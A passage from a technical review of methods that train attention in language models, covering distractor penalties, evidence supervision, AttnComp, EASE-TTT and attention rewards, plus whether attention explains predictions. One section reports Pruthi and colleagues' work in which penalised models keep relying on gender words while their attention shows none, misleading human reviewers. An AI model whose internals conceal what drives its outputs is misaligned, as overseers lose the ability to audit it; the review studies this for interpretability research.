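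The penalty was also very weak. In a conversation of eight messages, a distractor with 47.7% of an equal share of attention has a weight of about 0.06. Two such distractors give a squared penalty of about 0.0009, whereas the main loss at a perplexity of 44.6 is about 3.8 per word. A penalty this small could still change the attention weights if those weights hardly affected the main loss, and it would be larger in conversations where a distractor attracted more attention. But the penalty's small size adds to the doubt about whether it caused the difference.

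The penalty and the DAS ratio both depend on the attention weights, so even a reliable fall in the ratio would mainly confirm that training had changed those weights as intended. Showing that the model was less distracted would require a separate measure, such as human ratings of its replies with and without distractors. The paper reports no such ratings and no automatic scores for the replies.

The paper reports only one measure of output, perplexity. Apart from the two worst models, all 23 variants had values between 43.2 and 45.4 on conversations without distractors. At an insertion probability of 0.7, StaticUI's perplexity was 44.1 with augmentation alone and 44.9 with the penalty, so the penalty didn't improve perplexity either. Xing and Gulla left out the perplexities for conversations with distractors because they were similar. The distractors therefore seem to have done little harm,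 which left little for a penalty to correct.

Similar perplexities don't show that the models were good at ignoring distractors, though, because a model that mostly ignores the earlier conversation would also be little affected by two stray messages in it. *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* (2019) reports that when LSTM and transformer chat models were given altered conversation histories, perplexity changed very little in most cases, even after extreme alterations. It concludes that such models use far from all the information available to them.

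The results may not carry over to transformers, which have far more attention weights to change. In the LSTM, information from the distractors can also reach the decoder in ways the penalty doesn't cover. The encoder reads the distractors before it reaches the last message, and StaticUI's additional LSTM passes information from every message straight to the decoder.

### Follow-ups

No one appears to have published a repeat of this experiment with a transformer. Xing and Gulla still listed that as future work when the paper came out in conference proceedings in 2023.

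Xing and Gulla next tried removing unimportant messages instead of penalising attention to them. In *Improving Context-Awareness on Multi-Turn Dialogue Modeling with Extractive Summarization Techniques* (2023), they used two summarisation methods to filter the messages and tested the resulting models in the same way. Xing's doctoral thesis, *Multi-Turn Generation-Based Conversational Agents in Open Domains* (2024), reports that the better filter improved the DAS ratio by 23%, compared with about 10% for training with distractors and the penalty. Both figures measure attention, so they don't show whether either method improved the replies.

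There is related work on similar penalties for transformers. Mohsin and colleagues write that penalties on attention to irrelevant passages reduce distraction, but the work they cite for this is on fine-tuning with noisy examples and on filtering. *AttnComp* (2025) trains attention weights on documents labelled as relevant or irrelevant, but the weights belong to a separate component that shortens the input, not to the model that writes the answer. Its training also directs attention to the instruction when none of the documents is relevant.

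*Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) applies a squared penalty to attribution scores, which estimate how much each word contributes to the model's output. The penalty is averaged over the flagged words alone, so unlike Xing and Gulla's, it doesn't shrink as the rest of the input grows. The tests were on sentiment classification, with no inserted passages to ignore. The penalty was the most important part of the training method, and using it without the method's other auxiliary loss gave the best results on the hardest transfers between domains.

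## Training attention toward the evidence

An attention penalty requires labels for the text that a model should ignore. A developer can instead label the evidence and train the model to attend to it. The two approaches are mathematically identical when every token is either evidence or a distractor. Real inputs also contain neutral tokens, such as the start token and the words of the question, so the two approaches behave differently in practice.

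### When penalising distractors equals rewarding evidence

Let e be the attention mass on the evidence and p the attention mass on the distractors. If the input has no other tokens, e + p = 1, and therefore

−log(1 − p) = −log e

The left side is the log penalty, and the right side is the "evidence loss", which falls as the evidence gains attention. Without the question word and the filler, the evidence in the four-token example gets 0.62 of the attention, the distractor gets 0.38, and both losses are 0.47.

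This equality fails when there are neutral tokens. If they receive attention mass u, then 1 − p = e + u, so attention to a neutral token reduces the log penalty as much as attention to the evidence does. In the full four-token example, the log penalty is 0.34 and the evidence loss is 0.75. If training moved all of the distractor's attention to the filler, the penalty would fall to zero while the evidence loss stayed at 0.75.

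A third option is a ratio loss, −log(e/p), which compares the two masses directly. The table shows how each loss acts on the attention scores in the example. A positive gradient again means that training lowers the score.

| Token | Attention weight | Log penalty | Evidence loss | Ratio loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0.47 | −0.19 | −0.53 | −1 |
| Question word | 0.17 | −0.07 | +0.17 | 0 |
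| Filler | 0.06 | −0.03 | +0.06 | 0 |
| Distractor | 0.29 | +0.29 | +0.29 | +1 |

The log penalty and the evidence loss push the distractor's score down equally hard, but the penalty raises the scores of neutral tokens while the evidence loss lowers them. The ratio loss leaves neutral scores alone, but its push on the distractor and evidence scores never weakens. With one evidence token and one distractor, the loss is the distractor's score minus the evidence token's score, which can keep falling without limit.

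The evidence loss is not always the better choice. In the version of the example with a start token, about 87% of the loss's downward push on attention would fall on that token and 7% on the distractor. That could help a head that should attend to the evidence, but it could disrupt the other functions of a head that puts its spare attention on the start token.

### Human explanations as attention targets

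Before large language models were common, researchers were already training models to attend to useful words. In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) worked on a task in which a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the premise "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" contradicts the hypothesis "A dog is sleeping in his bed". A crowdworker explained that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims.

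The researchers turned such explanations into attention targets. Words that appear in both the explanation and the sentences share a total weight of 1 equally, apart from common words such as "a", and all other tokens have a target of 0. In this example, "swims", "sleeping" and the two occurrences of "dog" get 0.25 each. Crowdworkers had also highlighted important words directly, and the best results came from averaging the targets from the two sources. The training loss was

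L = L_task + (λ/H) Σₕ Σᵢ (aₕᵢ − dᵢ)²

where dᵢ is the target for token i, aₕᵢ is its attention weight in head h, and H is the number of supervised heads. The loss covered only the attention from BERT's special first token in the last layer, which worked better than earlier layers. Supervising all 12 heads of that layer improved accuracy, but supervising only the three most responsive heads improved it more. λ was 1.

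The model trained on 550,152 sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset. The table shows its percentage accuracy on SNLI and four other tests. The first two rows are averages over 25 training runs. SNLI-hard contains pairs that a model reading only the hypothesis gets wrong, and MNLI is a separate dataset for the same task. HANS contains pairs on which simple grammatical shortcuts fail, and ANLI contains pairs that people wrote to be difficult for models.

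| Attention targets | SNLI | SNLI-hard | MNLI | HANS | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.77 | 79.36 | 72.40 | 56.83 | 31.81 |
| Words from explanations | 90.17 | 80.15 | 73.28 | 58.42 | 31.41 |
| Shuffled | 89.50 | 78.84 | 71.37 | – | – |

The gains are small but mostly reliable. The largest is on HANS, though it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing on seven datasets. The model didn't improve on ANLI, where premises are several sentences long, so the method may not help on long inputs.

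For the last row of the table, Stacey and colleagues shuffled the targets among the words of each sentence, which made accuracy worse than with no targets. The improvement therefore depends on which words the targets favour, and isn't a general benefit of constraining attention. More attention to the premise wasn't enough by itself to raise accuracy either. Supervising all 12 heads raised the share of the first token's attention that went to the premise and the separator after it from 23% without targets to 51%. The shuffled targets called for just as much attention to the premise, because the researchers shuffled each sentence separately, but accuracy still fell.

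Another approach is to train a model to generate the explanations. Stacey and colleagues' version of an earlier system that does this raised accuracy by 1.02 percentage points on SNLI but lowered it by 0.85 on MNLI. Attention targets raised accuracy by 0.40 points on SNLI and 0.88 on MNLI. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the generating system combines four models and has about four times as many parameters in total. With DeBERTa, a stronger model than BERT, attention targets raised SNLI accuracy by 0.1 points.

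### An added layer that scores documents

*AttnComp* trains an attention layer to select which retrieved documents a language model reads. Its compressor consists of the first 13 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and this added layer. In the added layer, the question's tokens attend to the documents and to an instruction placed before them. The researchers built it from 16 heads of the model's 14th layer, because heads in the middle layers already attended most to the evidence. Training changes only the added layer, which has about 0.5% of the parameters.

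A document's score s is the attention mass on its tokens, averaged over the question's tokens. The loss contains −log s for each relevant document and −log(1 − s) for each irrelevant one, so it rewards attention to evidence and penalises attention to distractors. The scores of the instruction and all the documents sum to 1, so reducing one part of the loss usually reduces the other.

The loss differs from −log e when a question has several relevant documents. If two of them share 0.9 of the attention, an even split gives a loss of 1.60 for the pair, while a split of 0.8 and 0.1 gives 2.53. The evidence loss is 0.11 in both cases because it depends only on the total. Having a separate term for each document is useful for questions that combine facts from two documents, since a compressor that attends almost entirely to one might discard the other.

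A further term, with a weight of 0.8, rewards attention to the instruction when every document is irrelevant and penalises it otherwise. This lets the developer choose where attention should go when the input contains no evidence, which the plain penalty does not specify.

The relevance labels come from the model's own attention, through an automatic procedure:

1. Shuffle the 100 documents retrieved for a question and let the untrained compressor select some of them.
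2. Repeat this with other orders, for three rounds in total, and label a document relevant only if every round selects it.
3. Ask a language model to answer the question from the relevant documents, and keep the labels if the answer is correct.
4. If the answer is wrong, ask again with all 100 documents. Discard the example if this answer is correct. If it is also wrong, replace the selected documents with random ones and label everything irrelevant.

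The procedure produced 8,000 training examples, including 2,000 with no relevant documents. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can answer 23.6% of questions from the same source, HotpotQA, without any documents, so the correctness check will have passed some irrelevant documents as relevant. The check also can't show that each selected document was needed.

After training, the compressor passes on the highest-scoring documents until their scores and the instruction's add up to 0.95, or until the next document scores below 0.01. This shortened the input by a factor of 17, and the language model that reads the documents averaged 44.2% accuracy on five question-answering datasets, compared with 42.3% when it read all 100 documents. An untrained compressor set to the same average reduction also reached 42.3%, so training added 1.9 points on average, ranging from a gain of 5.7 on 2WikiMultiHopQA to a loss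 of 1.8 on Natural Questions.

Without training, the compressor could also reach 44.2% if it kept more text, shrinking the input by a factor of only 6.2. Training therefore mainly allowed it to discard more text without losing accuracy. When the researchers replaced the reading model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which handles long inputs better, accuracy averaged 43.4% both with the selected documents and with all 100. Selecting documents still saved time but no longer improved average accuracy.

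### Attention to images and system prompts

When a model reads images, software can label the image tokens automatically because it already tracks which tokens come from the image. In *From Narrow to Panoramic Vision*, Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained such models to attend more to the image and less to the system prompt, the general instructions at the start of the input. They had compared ten models with about 7 billion parameters each and found that the ratio of image attention to system-prompt attention correlated strongly with scores on visual reasoning tests (r = 0.96). The ten models also differed in their training, so the correlation alone doesn't show that attention caused the higher scores.

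Their objective adds two terms to the main loss. One is the negative logarithm of the average attention to image tokens, and the other is the logarithm of the average attention to system tokens. Both have a weight of 0.15 and cover every head in every layer. Because the weights are equal, the two terms together amount to the ratio loss, with the image in place of the evidence and the system prompt in place of the distractors. Neither term includes attention to the user's text.

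Unlike the log penalty, the term for the system prompt doesn't weaken as attention to its target falls. It stops only when average attention is close to 0.000001, a constant the researchers add to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The system prompt comes first in the input, so it probably includes the attention sink. Some of the attention that the loss moves to the image may therefore have had no effect where it was.

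Luo and colleagues also used three models to generate 30,600 new training examples. The first described each image, the second reasoned from the description, and the third added phrases such as "check the image again". The table shows the effect of these examples separately from that of the attention losses, with scores averaged over seven tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision |
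|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 37.2 |
| New examples | 51.0 | 43.2 |
| New examples and attention losses | 52.6 | 44.0 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with an attention reward | 56.1 | 46.7 |

The attention losses added 1.6 points for the Qwen model and 0.8 for the Llama model. The new examples added more for both models. For the Qwen model, the new examples alone raised the attention ratio from 7.5 to 10.1, and adding the losses raised it to 13.8. The experiment doesn't test the two losses separately, so it can't show whether encouraging attention to the image or suppressing attention to the system prompt did more. It also doesn't show how much the attention reward contributed in the last row, because there is no version with reinforcement learning alone.

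The loss also rewards attention to all parts of the image equally, though a question may concern only one corner. If the input contained a distracting image, as in *Back to the Question*, the loss would reward attention to that image too.

### Adjusting attention for each question

The methods so far train a model once, before anyone uses it. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EASE-TTT*, adjust the model separately for each question, which is known as test-time training. It works as follows:

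1. Split the long input into chunks of around 512 tokens.
2. Measure how much better the model predicts the question's words when each chunk comes before them, and select the four chunks that help most.
3. Set a target that divides 60% of the attention evenly among the selected tokens and 40% evenly among the rest of the input.
4. Over 15 updates, change the model so that its attention moves closer to this target.
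5. Answer the question from the full input.

Only the calculation of queries changes, through small added matrices, so the program can reuse the keys and values instead of processing the whole input again after every update. The loss covers the attention from the question's last token in layer 14, averaged over the heads. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

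D(π‖a) = Σᵢ πᵢ log(πᵢ/aᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the target for token i and aᵢ is its attention weight. The gradient on a token's score is aᵢ − πᵢ, so a score rises only while the token is below its target. If the selected chunks already receive more than 60% of the attention, the loss reduces their share. Moderate targets like this protect the model from bad selections, since it can still attend to evidence outside the selected chunks.

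Bad selections are likely because the second step measures whether a chunk fits the question, not whether it helps answer it. A hard negative about the same people or events could easily rank near the top.

The next table gives average scores on six long-document question-answering tasks. In the middle column, the model also trains on each input before answering, but it learns to predict the text of randomly chosen passages.

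| Model | No test-time training | Random passages, next-token loss | Selected chunks, attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.5 | 22.4 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.0 | 28.7 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19.7 | 25.3 | 25.8 |

Most of the improvement over no training also occurs with random passages, which don't identify the evidence. For the Llama model, the remaining difference of 0.5 comes from one task, without which the attention loss would be slightly behind. The two methods also use different learning rates and numbers of updates.

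A better comparison trains Qwen3-1.7B on the selected chunks in both cases and changes only the loss. The model scored 36.6 on HotpotQA when trained with the attention loss and 30.5 when trained to predict the chunks' text. The differences were smaller on the other two tasks in this comparison: 39.2 against 37.0 on QASPER, and 44.6 against 43.7 on MultiFieldQA. This is good evidence that the attention loss itself has an effect, at least in one small model. But predicting a chunk's text is a weak alternative, because it never requires the model to connect the chunk with the question.

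Yuan and colleagues didn't test shuffled or random chunks as attention targets, so their results can't show how much the choice of chunks matters. Replacing their selection method with an ordinary keyword search lowered scores by only 0.1 to 0.8 points. Either both methods find the evidence about equally well, or the model benefits partly from spreading its attention more evenly over the input. A control like the one Stacey and colleagues used would distinguish these explanations.

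### Which layers to supervise

Yuan and colleagues also varied the supervised layer in Qwen3-1.7B. Intermediate layers gave better results than very early layers or the last one. They suggest that early layers are still collecting basic information from the text, while changes in the last layer come too late to affect much of the computation. Their default, layer 14, is halfway through the 28 layers of the Qwen3 models but close to the end of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16. If they used the same layer in Llama, that might partly explain its small gain.

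*AttnComp* also found the middle layers most useful. Before training, the compressor's accuracy was 44.2% when it kept 13 layers, 12.4% with 7, and about 26% with 23 or 31. After training, all of these versions scored between 41.8% and 44.2%. The middle layers therefore do better mainly because their attention already separates relevant from irrelevant text, and training can largely make up for low initial accuracy.

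The result for BERT, where the last layer worked best, doesn't necessarily conflict with this. BERT's classifier reads the first token's vector straight after that layer, so the supervised attention directly shapes the prediction. Training also raised the premise's share of attention in the preceding layer, which the loss didn't cover, from 31% to about 54%.

### Rewarding attention without token labels

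Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Attention Learning*, used correct answers to train attention, without labelling any tokens. They started from GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a question (eight in this case) and training favours those that earn more than the average reward. To this they added

λ·A·JSD(a, a_old)

A is the advantage, which is positive for an answer better than the group's average and negative for a worse one. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and never exceeds 0.69. Here it compares the model's current attention, a, with its attention when it generated the answer, a_old. The term is meant to reinforce attention patterns that led to good answers and discourage those that led to bad ones. It uses only the last layer's attention, averaged over the heads.

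This term is a much less direct signal than a label. It has no gradient when the current attention equals the old attention, as it does at the first update after the model writes its answers, so it takes effect only after other updates have moved the attention. It then pulls the attention back to where it was if the answer was good, and pushes it further in the direction it has moved if the answer was bad. For example, if an update raised a distractor's weight from 0.29 to 0.32 after a wrong answer, the term would raise it further.

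The model nevertheless did better than with GRPO alone, using the same data and answer rewards. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved on all eight image tests and six of seven video tests. Its score rose from 68.6 to 73.3 on V*, which requires finding small details in large images, and from 70.7 to 74.1 on NExT-QA, a video test.

Part of this gain may come from preventing damage. GRPO alone lowered the original model's score on six of the eight image tests, including V*, where it had scored 70.7. A term that pulls attention back after good answers limits such changes. To test whether the advantage matters, Li and colleagues would need a version that limits changes in attention equally for all answers.

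They also trained a version that answers without written reasoning, and it beat GRPO on five of the seven video tests. They take this as evidence for the attention term, but they did not compare it with a version of GRPO without reasoning, so leaving out the reasoning could have caused the improvement.

In a separate experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model learned to match both the attention and the output probabilities of a 32-billion-parameter model. It scored higher than with output matching alone on seven of eight image tests and five of seven video tests, and tied on the other two video tests. Here the loss does specify where the model should attend, though the larger model may itself attend to distractors.

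### The cost of labels and the value of controls

These methods differ greatly in how they get their targets and in how well their experiments isolate the attention loss.

| Method | Source of the targets | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stacey and colleagues | Human explanations | Same targets, shuffled |
| *AttnComp* | The model's own attention, checked against known answers | Same compressor, untrained |
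| Luo and colleagues | Type of token | Same examples, no attention losses |
| Yuan and colleagues | The model's predictions of the question | Same chunks, next-token loss |
| Li and colleagues | Whether the answer is correct | Same reinforcement learning, no attention term |

Human explanations are the most expensive labels, and a developer would need to collect them again for a new task. Labels based on token type are free but can't separate relevant from irrelevant text. The other sources need no human labelling of tokens but take computing time. Yuan and colleagues' method repeats that computation for every question, averaging 9.1 seconds per question on three tasks, compared with 6.7 for test-time training on random passages.

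Missing labels affect the losses differently. *AttnComp* reports that many question-answering datasets label only a few of the relevant documents. An evidence loss would treat the unlabelled ones as distractors and lower their scores. The log penalty on inserted distractors would raise those scores, but it would also raise the scores of irrelevant text that was already there, which the evidence loss would lower. The better choice therefore depends partly on which labels are more complete. A developer who inserts the distractors will usually have complete labels only for those.

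The comparisons by Luo, Yuan and Li and their colleagues separate the effect of the attention term from that of the data, and in all three the results were better with the attention term. *AttnComp* does not test any other way of using its labels, so its results show that training helped, but not that an attention loss was the best use of the labels. None of the five studies compares a penalty on distractors with a reward for evidence on the same examples.

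Evidence labels can also serve as training targets. *Attention-guided Evidence Grounding for Spoken Question Answering* (2026) describes training a speech model to write out only the passages that contain the evidence, using the ordinary next-token loss. The paper argues that the model can't do this well without shifting its attention to those passages. The choice of training examples may matter too. *LongCrafter* (2026) compares models trained on different synthetic datasets of long documents. The models trained on the paper's own dataset placed the most attention on the evidence, wherever it appeared in the input.

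## When attention falls but influence remains

An attention penalty lowers the attention weights on the labelled tokens, but those tokens can still affect the answer. Pruthi and colleagues showed this by applying the log penalty to words that their models needed. Attention to the words nearly vanished, yet accuracy usually stayed the same. The result applies only partly to irrelevant distractors, because training doesn't reward a model for using them. Still, lower attention alone doesn't show that a distractor has lost its influence.

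### A penalty on words the model needed

Pruthi and colleagues trained classifiers to judge whether a film review was positive or negative. They appended the opening sentence of a random Wikipedia article to each review, then penalised attention to the review rather than to the Wikipedia sentence. A model that did not use the review would have to guess and would be right about half the time.

The experiments used an embedding model, a BiLSTM and BERT. The embedding model gives each word a fixed vector and takes one weighted sum of these vectors, so words can't exchange information before the attention step. The BiLSTM reads the text in both directions with recurrent networks before the attention step, which adds information about neighbouring words to each position's vector.

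The table gives percentages. In the BERT row, the penalty applies to the head that attends most to the review, and the attention figures are for that head.

| Model | Accuracy, review deleted | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, λ = 1 | Attention to review, no penalty | Attention to review, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 48.9 | 70.7 | 48.4 | 48.4 | 8.7 |
| BiLSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 | 61.0 | 77.7 | 0.07 |
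| BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 90.2 | 96.2 | under 0.001 |

BERT kept almost all of its accuracy with practically no measured attention on the review, which was the only useful text. The embedding model's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so the penalty did remove the review's influence on that model. The BiLSTM kept about 43% of the accuracy that the review had added, even though it placed far less attention on the review than the embedding model did.

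Pruthi and colleagues suspected that the two smaller models had too few parameters to satisfy both losses. Habacker, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*, tested this by making the word vectors two and four times as long, but accuracy fell just as far. They suggest instead that accuracy fell because the penalty covered the entire review, which left the models no other words to judge it by.

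Habacker and colleagues ran each setting five times and confirmed the main results. With their own version of BERT, accuracy on the reviews fell from about 91% to 85–86% at λ = 1, still far above guessing. They think small differences in training settings caused the larger drop.

### Information that moves before the penalised layer

Penalised tokens can still influence the output if their information spreads to other tokens before the model computes the penalised attention weights. Pruthi and colleagues tested this on short biographies they had labelled as male or female using only the pronouns. They trained a BiLSTM with a penalty on attention to the pronouns, then set its attention weights on the pronouns to zero. It still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly. A BiLSTM trained without pronouns classified 63.3% correctly, so the penalised model was using information about the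 pronouns that the recurrent network had already passed to other words.

Information could take a similar route in BERT. Habacker and colleagues learned from the original researchers that the penalty covered only the last of BERT's 12 layers. In the first 11, BERT's special classification token could attend to the review without penalty, and residual connections could carry that information to the end of the network. Blocking attention between masked and unmasked words did not prevent this, because the special token could attend to both. The BERT result is therefore strong evidence against penalising one late layer, but much weaker evidence against penalising all layers, which neither group tried.

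*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much each input token contributes to BERT's vectors. A token's contribution to the vector at its own position shrinks from layer to layer but usually remains the largest. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) found less mixing of information between tokens than earlier work had suggested. Even a little mixing could be enough in the pronoun task, since the model only has to move one binary fact to another position.

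### Long vectors with small weights

A penalised token can also keep its influence if its value vector grows as its attention weight shrinks. The token adds aᵢvᵢ to a head's output, so the length of its contribution is its weight multiplied by the length of its value vector. A weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 2 gives a contribution of length 1, and so does a weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 100. With λ at 1, the log penalty is 0.69 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

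Pruthi and colleagues observed this in the embedding model on the pronoun task. The pronouns' vectors grew considerably during training with the penalty, and the model was over 99% accurate with 0.8% of its attention on them. Setting that attention to zero cut accuracy to about 50%, so the small weights still carried the pronouns' influence. The vectors did not grow in the BiLSTM, which could move the information to other words instead.

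The embedding model uses the same vector to compute a word's score and its contribution. A penalised word's vector therefore has to grow in a direction that doesn't raise the score. A transformer computes keys and values with separate matrices, so it could in principle enlarge the value without changing the score. Pruthi and colleagues report growing vectors only for the embedding model, so it is unclear how readily a penalised transformer would develop them.

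Vector lengths already vary in ordinary transformers. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured the vectors that BERT's heads add up, after the output matrix has transformed them. Within a head, their lengths typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times the average. The special tokens that separate passages received large attention weights but tended to have short vectors where those weights were largest, so they contributed much less than their weights suggest. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that tokens with low attention weights in GPT-2 can have much longer vectors.

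A penalty on the product of attention weight and vector length would make it harder to offset a lower weight with a longer vector, but it would still miss information that had moved to other tokens. Length is also an imperfect measure of influence, because a contribution's effect depends on its direction too.

### Attention one or two positions away

Attention can also move to a nearby token that holds the same information. Pruthi and colleagues trained encoder-decoder models to copy or reverse sequences of up to 32 random tokens. Each output token depends on exactly one input token, and they penalised attention to that input token. On the reversal task, average attention to the penalised token fell from 94.1% to 0.01%, while accuracy was 99.8%. A model with no attention mechanism scored 84.1%, so attention still improved the penalised model's accuracy.

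In some runs, the attention had shifted by one or two positions, to tokens whose vectors already included information from their neighbours. In others, all of it went to the first position. Models that differed only in their random starting values developed different routes, so blocking a route found in one model may not help with another.

Performance fell more in translation from English to German. With λ at 1, attention to the matching source words fell from 20.6% to 1.1%, and the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 24.4 to 20.6. Without attention, the score was 14.9.

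In training against distraction, the equivalent shift would be to an unmasked token just after the distractor, such as the first word of the question.

### Does this happen with irrelevant text?

In these experiments, the task loss rose if the model stopped using the penalised words, and the penalty rose if the model attended to them. The training objective, which combined the two, was therefore lowest when the words affected the output without receiving much attention.

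A randomly chosen distractor carries no information about the target answer, so using it can't lower the average task loss except by fitting accidents of the training data. When the distractor makes the correct answer less likely, the loss rises. The task loss and the penalty both favour less influence from the distractor, so there is generally no training pressure to develop another route for that influence.

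Even before training with the penalty, a distractor can affect the answer through the question's tokens, and its influence in the intrusion heads can change while attention to it barely changes. Once the penalised weights are close to zero, the penalty has almost no gradient, so only the task loss acts on the remaining influence, as in distractor augmentation alone.

A distractor that correlates with the answer is more like the words Pruthi and colleagues penalised. The closest example is their occupation test, in which models had to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies and were penalised for attending to words that indicate gender. Most surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers strengthened the correlation by removing nine in ten of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons.

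| Model | Accuracy, gender words neutralised | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 93.8 | 96.3 | 96.2 |
| BiLSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 | 96.7 |
| BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 | 97.4 |

The gender words added only two to three percentage points, but all three models kept this gain under the penalty. Habacker and colleagues point out that other words the penalty didn't cover, including names such as "Mark", also reveal gender. Those words probably can't explain the retained gain, because the models trained on neutralised biographies could use them too and still did worse.

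Inserted distractors can correlate with the answer by accident. If every distractor in the training data names a wrong answer of the same type as the right one, as Jia and Liang's sentences do, a model could lower its task loss by rejecting whichever answer the distractor names. This requires using the distractor, so the penalty would favour ways of using it that don't show up in the attention weights. The model might then reject a correct answer because an irrelevant sentence mentions it.

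A developer can check for some of these correlations by removing the evidence from the training examples. If a model trained on the questions and distractors predicts the answers better than one trained on the questions alone, the distractors contain information about the answers. Drawing distractors at random from other examples should prevent most of these correlations.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

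Pruthi and colleagues wrote their paper during a dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from a trained classifier's original weights but left its output almost unchanged, and they often found them. They argue that if attention explained a prediction, moving it to very different words should change the prediction.

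Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that this test is uninformative when a task doesn't require attention. On some datasets, a model with fixed attention weights did as well as one that had learned them, so the small effect of changing the weights is no surprise. Pruthi and colleagues also object that the trained model never produces the alternative weights itself. Their method avoids this by changing the weights through training.

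Brunner and colleagues show mathematically that different attention weights can give the same output. Suppose a head attends to three tokens whose values are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the middle token's attention can fall from 0.4 to zero without changing the output. In general, when the number of tokens exceeds the length of the value vectors by more than one, infinitely many sets of weights usually give the same output. BERT's value vectors have 64 numbers, so this applies to inputs of more than 65 tokens.

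*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) partly defends using attention weights as explanations. It removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and shows that what remains is the same for any two sets of weights that give the same output. This can explain one head's output more precisely, but it can't trace information that moved between tokens in earlier layers.

Whether attention reflects importance may also depend on the task. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes a study in which attention agreed with other measures of importance on tasks with two texts but not on tasks with one. Answering a question about a passage involves two texts, so attention may be more informative there than in film reviews. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that neither side of the debate has definitive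 theoretical support.

Training attention to look reasonable doesn't make it a better guide to influence. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), people judged trained attention weights sensible 93.3% of the time, compared with 87.9% for untrained ones. But checking words in order of trained attention took an average of 17 attempts to find the most influential one, more than checking them at random. Three graduate students who saw the original attention weights of Pruthi and colleagues' occupation model thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. When they saw the penalised model's weights, they thought gender had influenced none, although both models relied on it.

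Most of this research used classifiers. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed attention in small text-generating models by adding a constant to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation. Attention to these tokens rose by 16–24%, but predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama models. The experiment is only weak evidence, because the researchers confirmed the rise for tokens five positions away but looked for effects at distances of 40 to 90. They also raised attention to ordinary words, so the test is of little use for judging the effect of lowering attention to distractors.

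Whatever the outcome of this dispute, attention could become a misleading explanation after a developer has used a penalty to train the model to lower it, even if it is a useful explanation in ordinary models.

### Testing influence directly

The simplest direct test is to delete the distractor and run the model again. If the answer changes, the distractor had an effect, whatever route it took. Replacing the distractor with neutral material of the same length also controls for input length. *Back to the Question* did this for models that read images. Adding five irrelevant images lowered average accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, while adding five black images of the same size lowered it by 3.2. About three quarters of the loss therefore came from the images' content.

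Blocking chosen attention paths, a technique called attention knockout, can show which route the influence takes. It uses a mask like the one in the four-token example. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) credits the technique to Geva and colleagues, and blocks attention in several layers at once because information can leak between positions. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) blocks attention in one layer at a time, and also cumulatively from either end of the model, to find which layers matter.

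*Back to the Question* used knockouts to block different attention paths in layers 9 to 17 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers. It did this on 2,323 questions that the model had answered correctly without distracting images but not with five of them, and also checked 4,118 questions that the model had answered correctly both times. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose it under every rotation of the answer options.

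| Attention blocked from distracting images to | Errors repaired | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 56% | 5% |
| Text tokens | 47% | 5% |
| The final position | 3% | 2% |

Blocking the path to the final position repaired almost none of the errors. In this model, a penalty on attention from that position alone would have left most of the influence in place, even if it reduced that attention to zero. Blocking the path to text tokens in all 28 layers repaired 57% of the errors, so the rest involved either other paths or the added length.

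A knockout changes the model's computation, which can itself cause errors, as it did when Liu hid neutral text. Researchers therefore need to block other paths for comparison. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which examines how a model matches names to descriptions, blocks attention between other groups of tokens in the same layers. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) blocks attention from a cultural identity to the item associated with it, then from an unrelated identity to the same item. If both blocks have the same effect, the effect isn't specific to the path being tested.

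Counting changed answers can miss smaller effects. Suppose a model gives three answer options probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 without a distractor, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with one. Its preferred answer is the same, but the second option is three times as likely. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the first distribution to the second is 0.12; it would be zero if the distractor had not changed the probabilities. For written answers, a simpler measure is the change in the correct answer's log-probability, which *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses for its knockouts.

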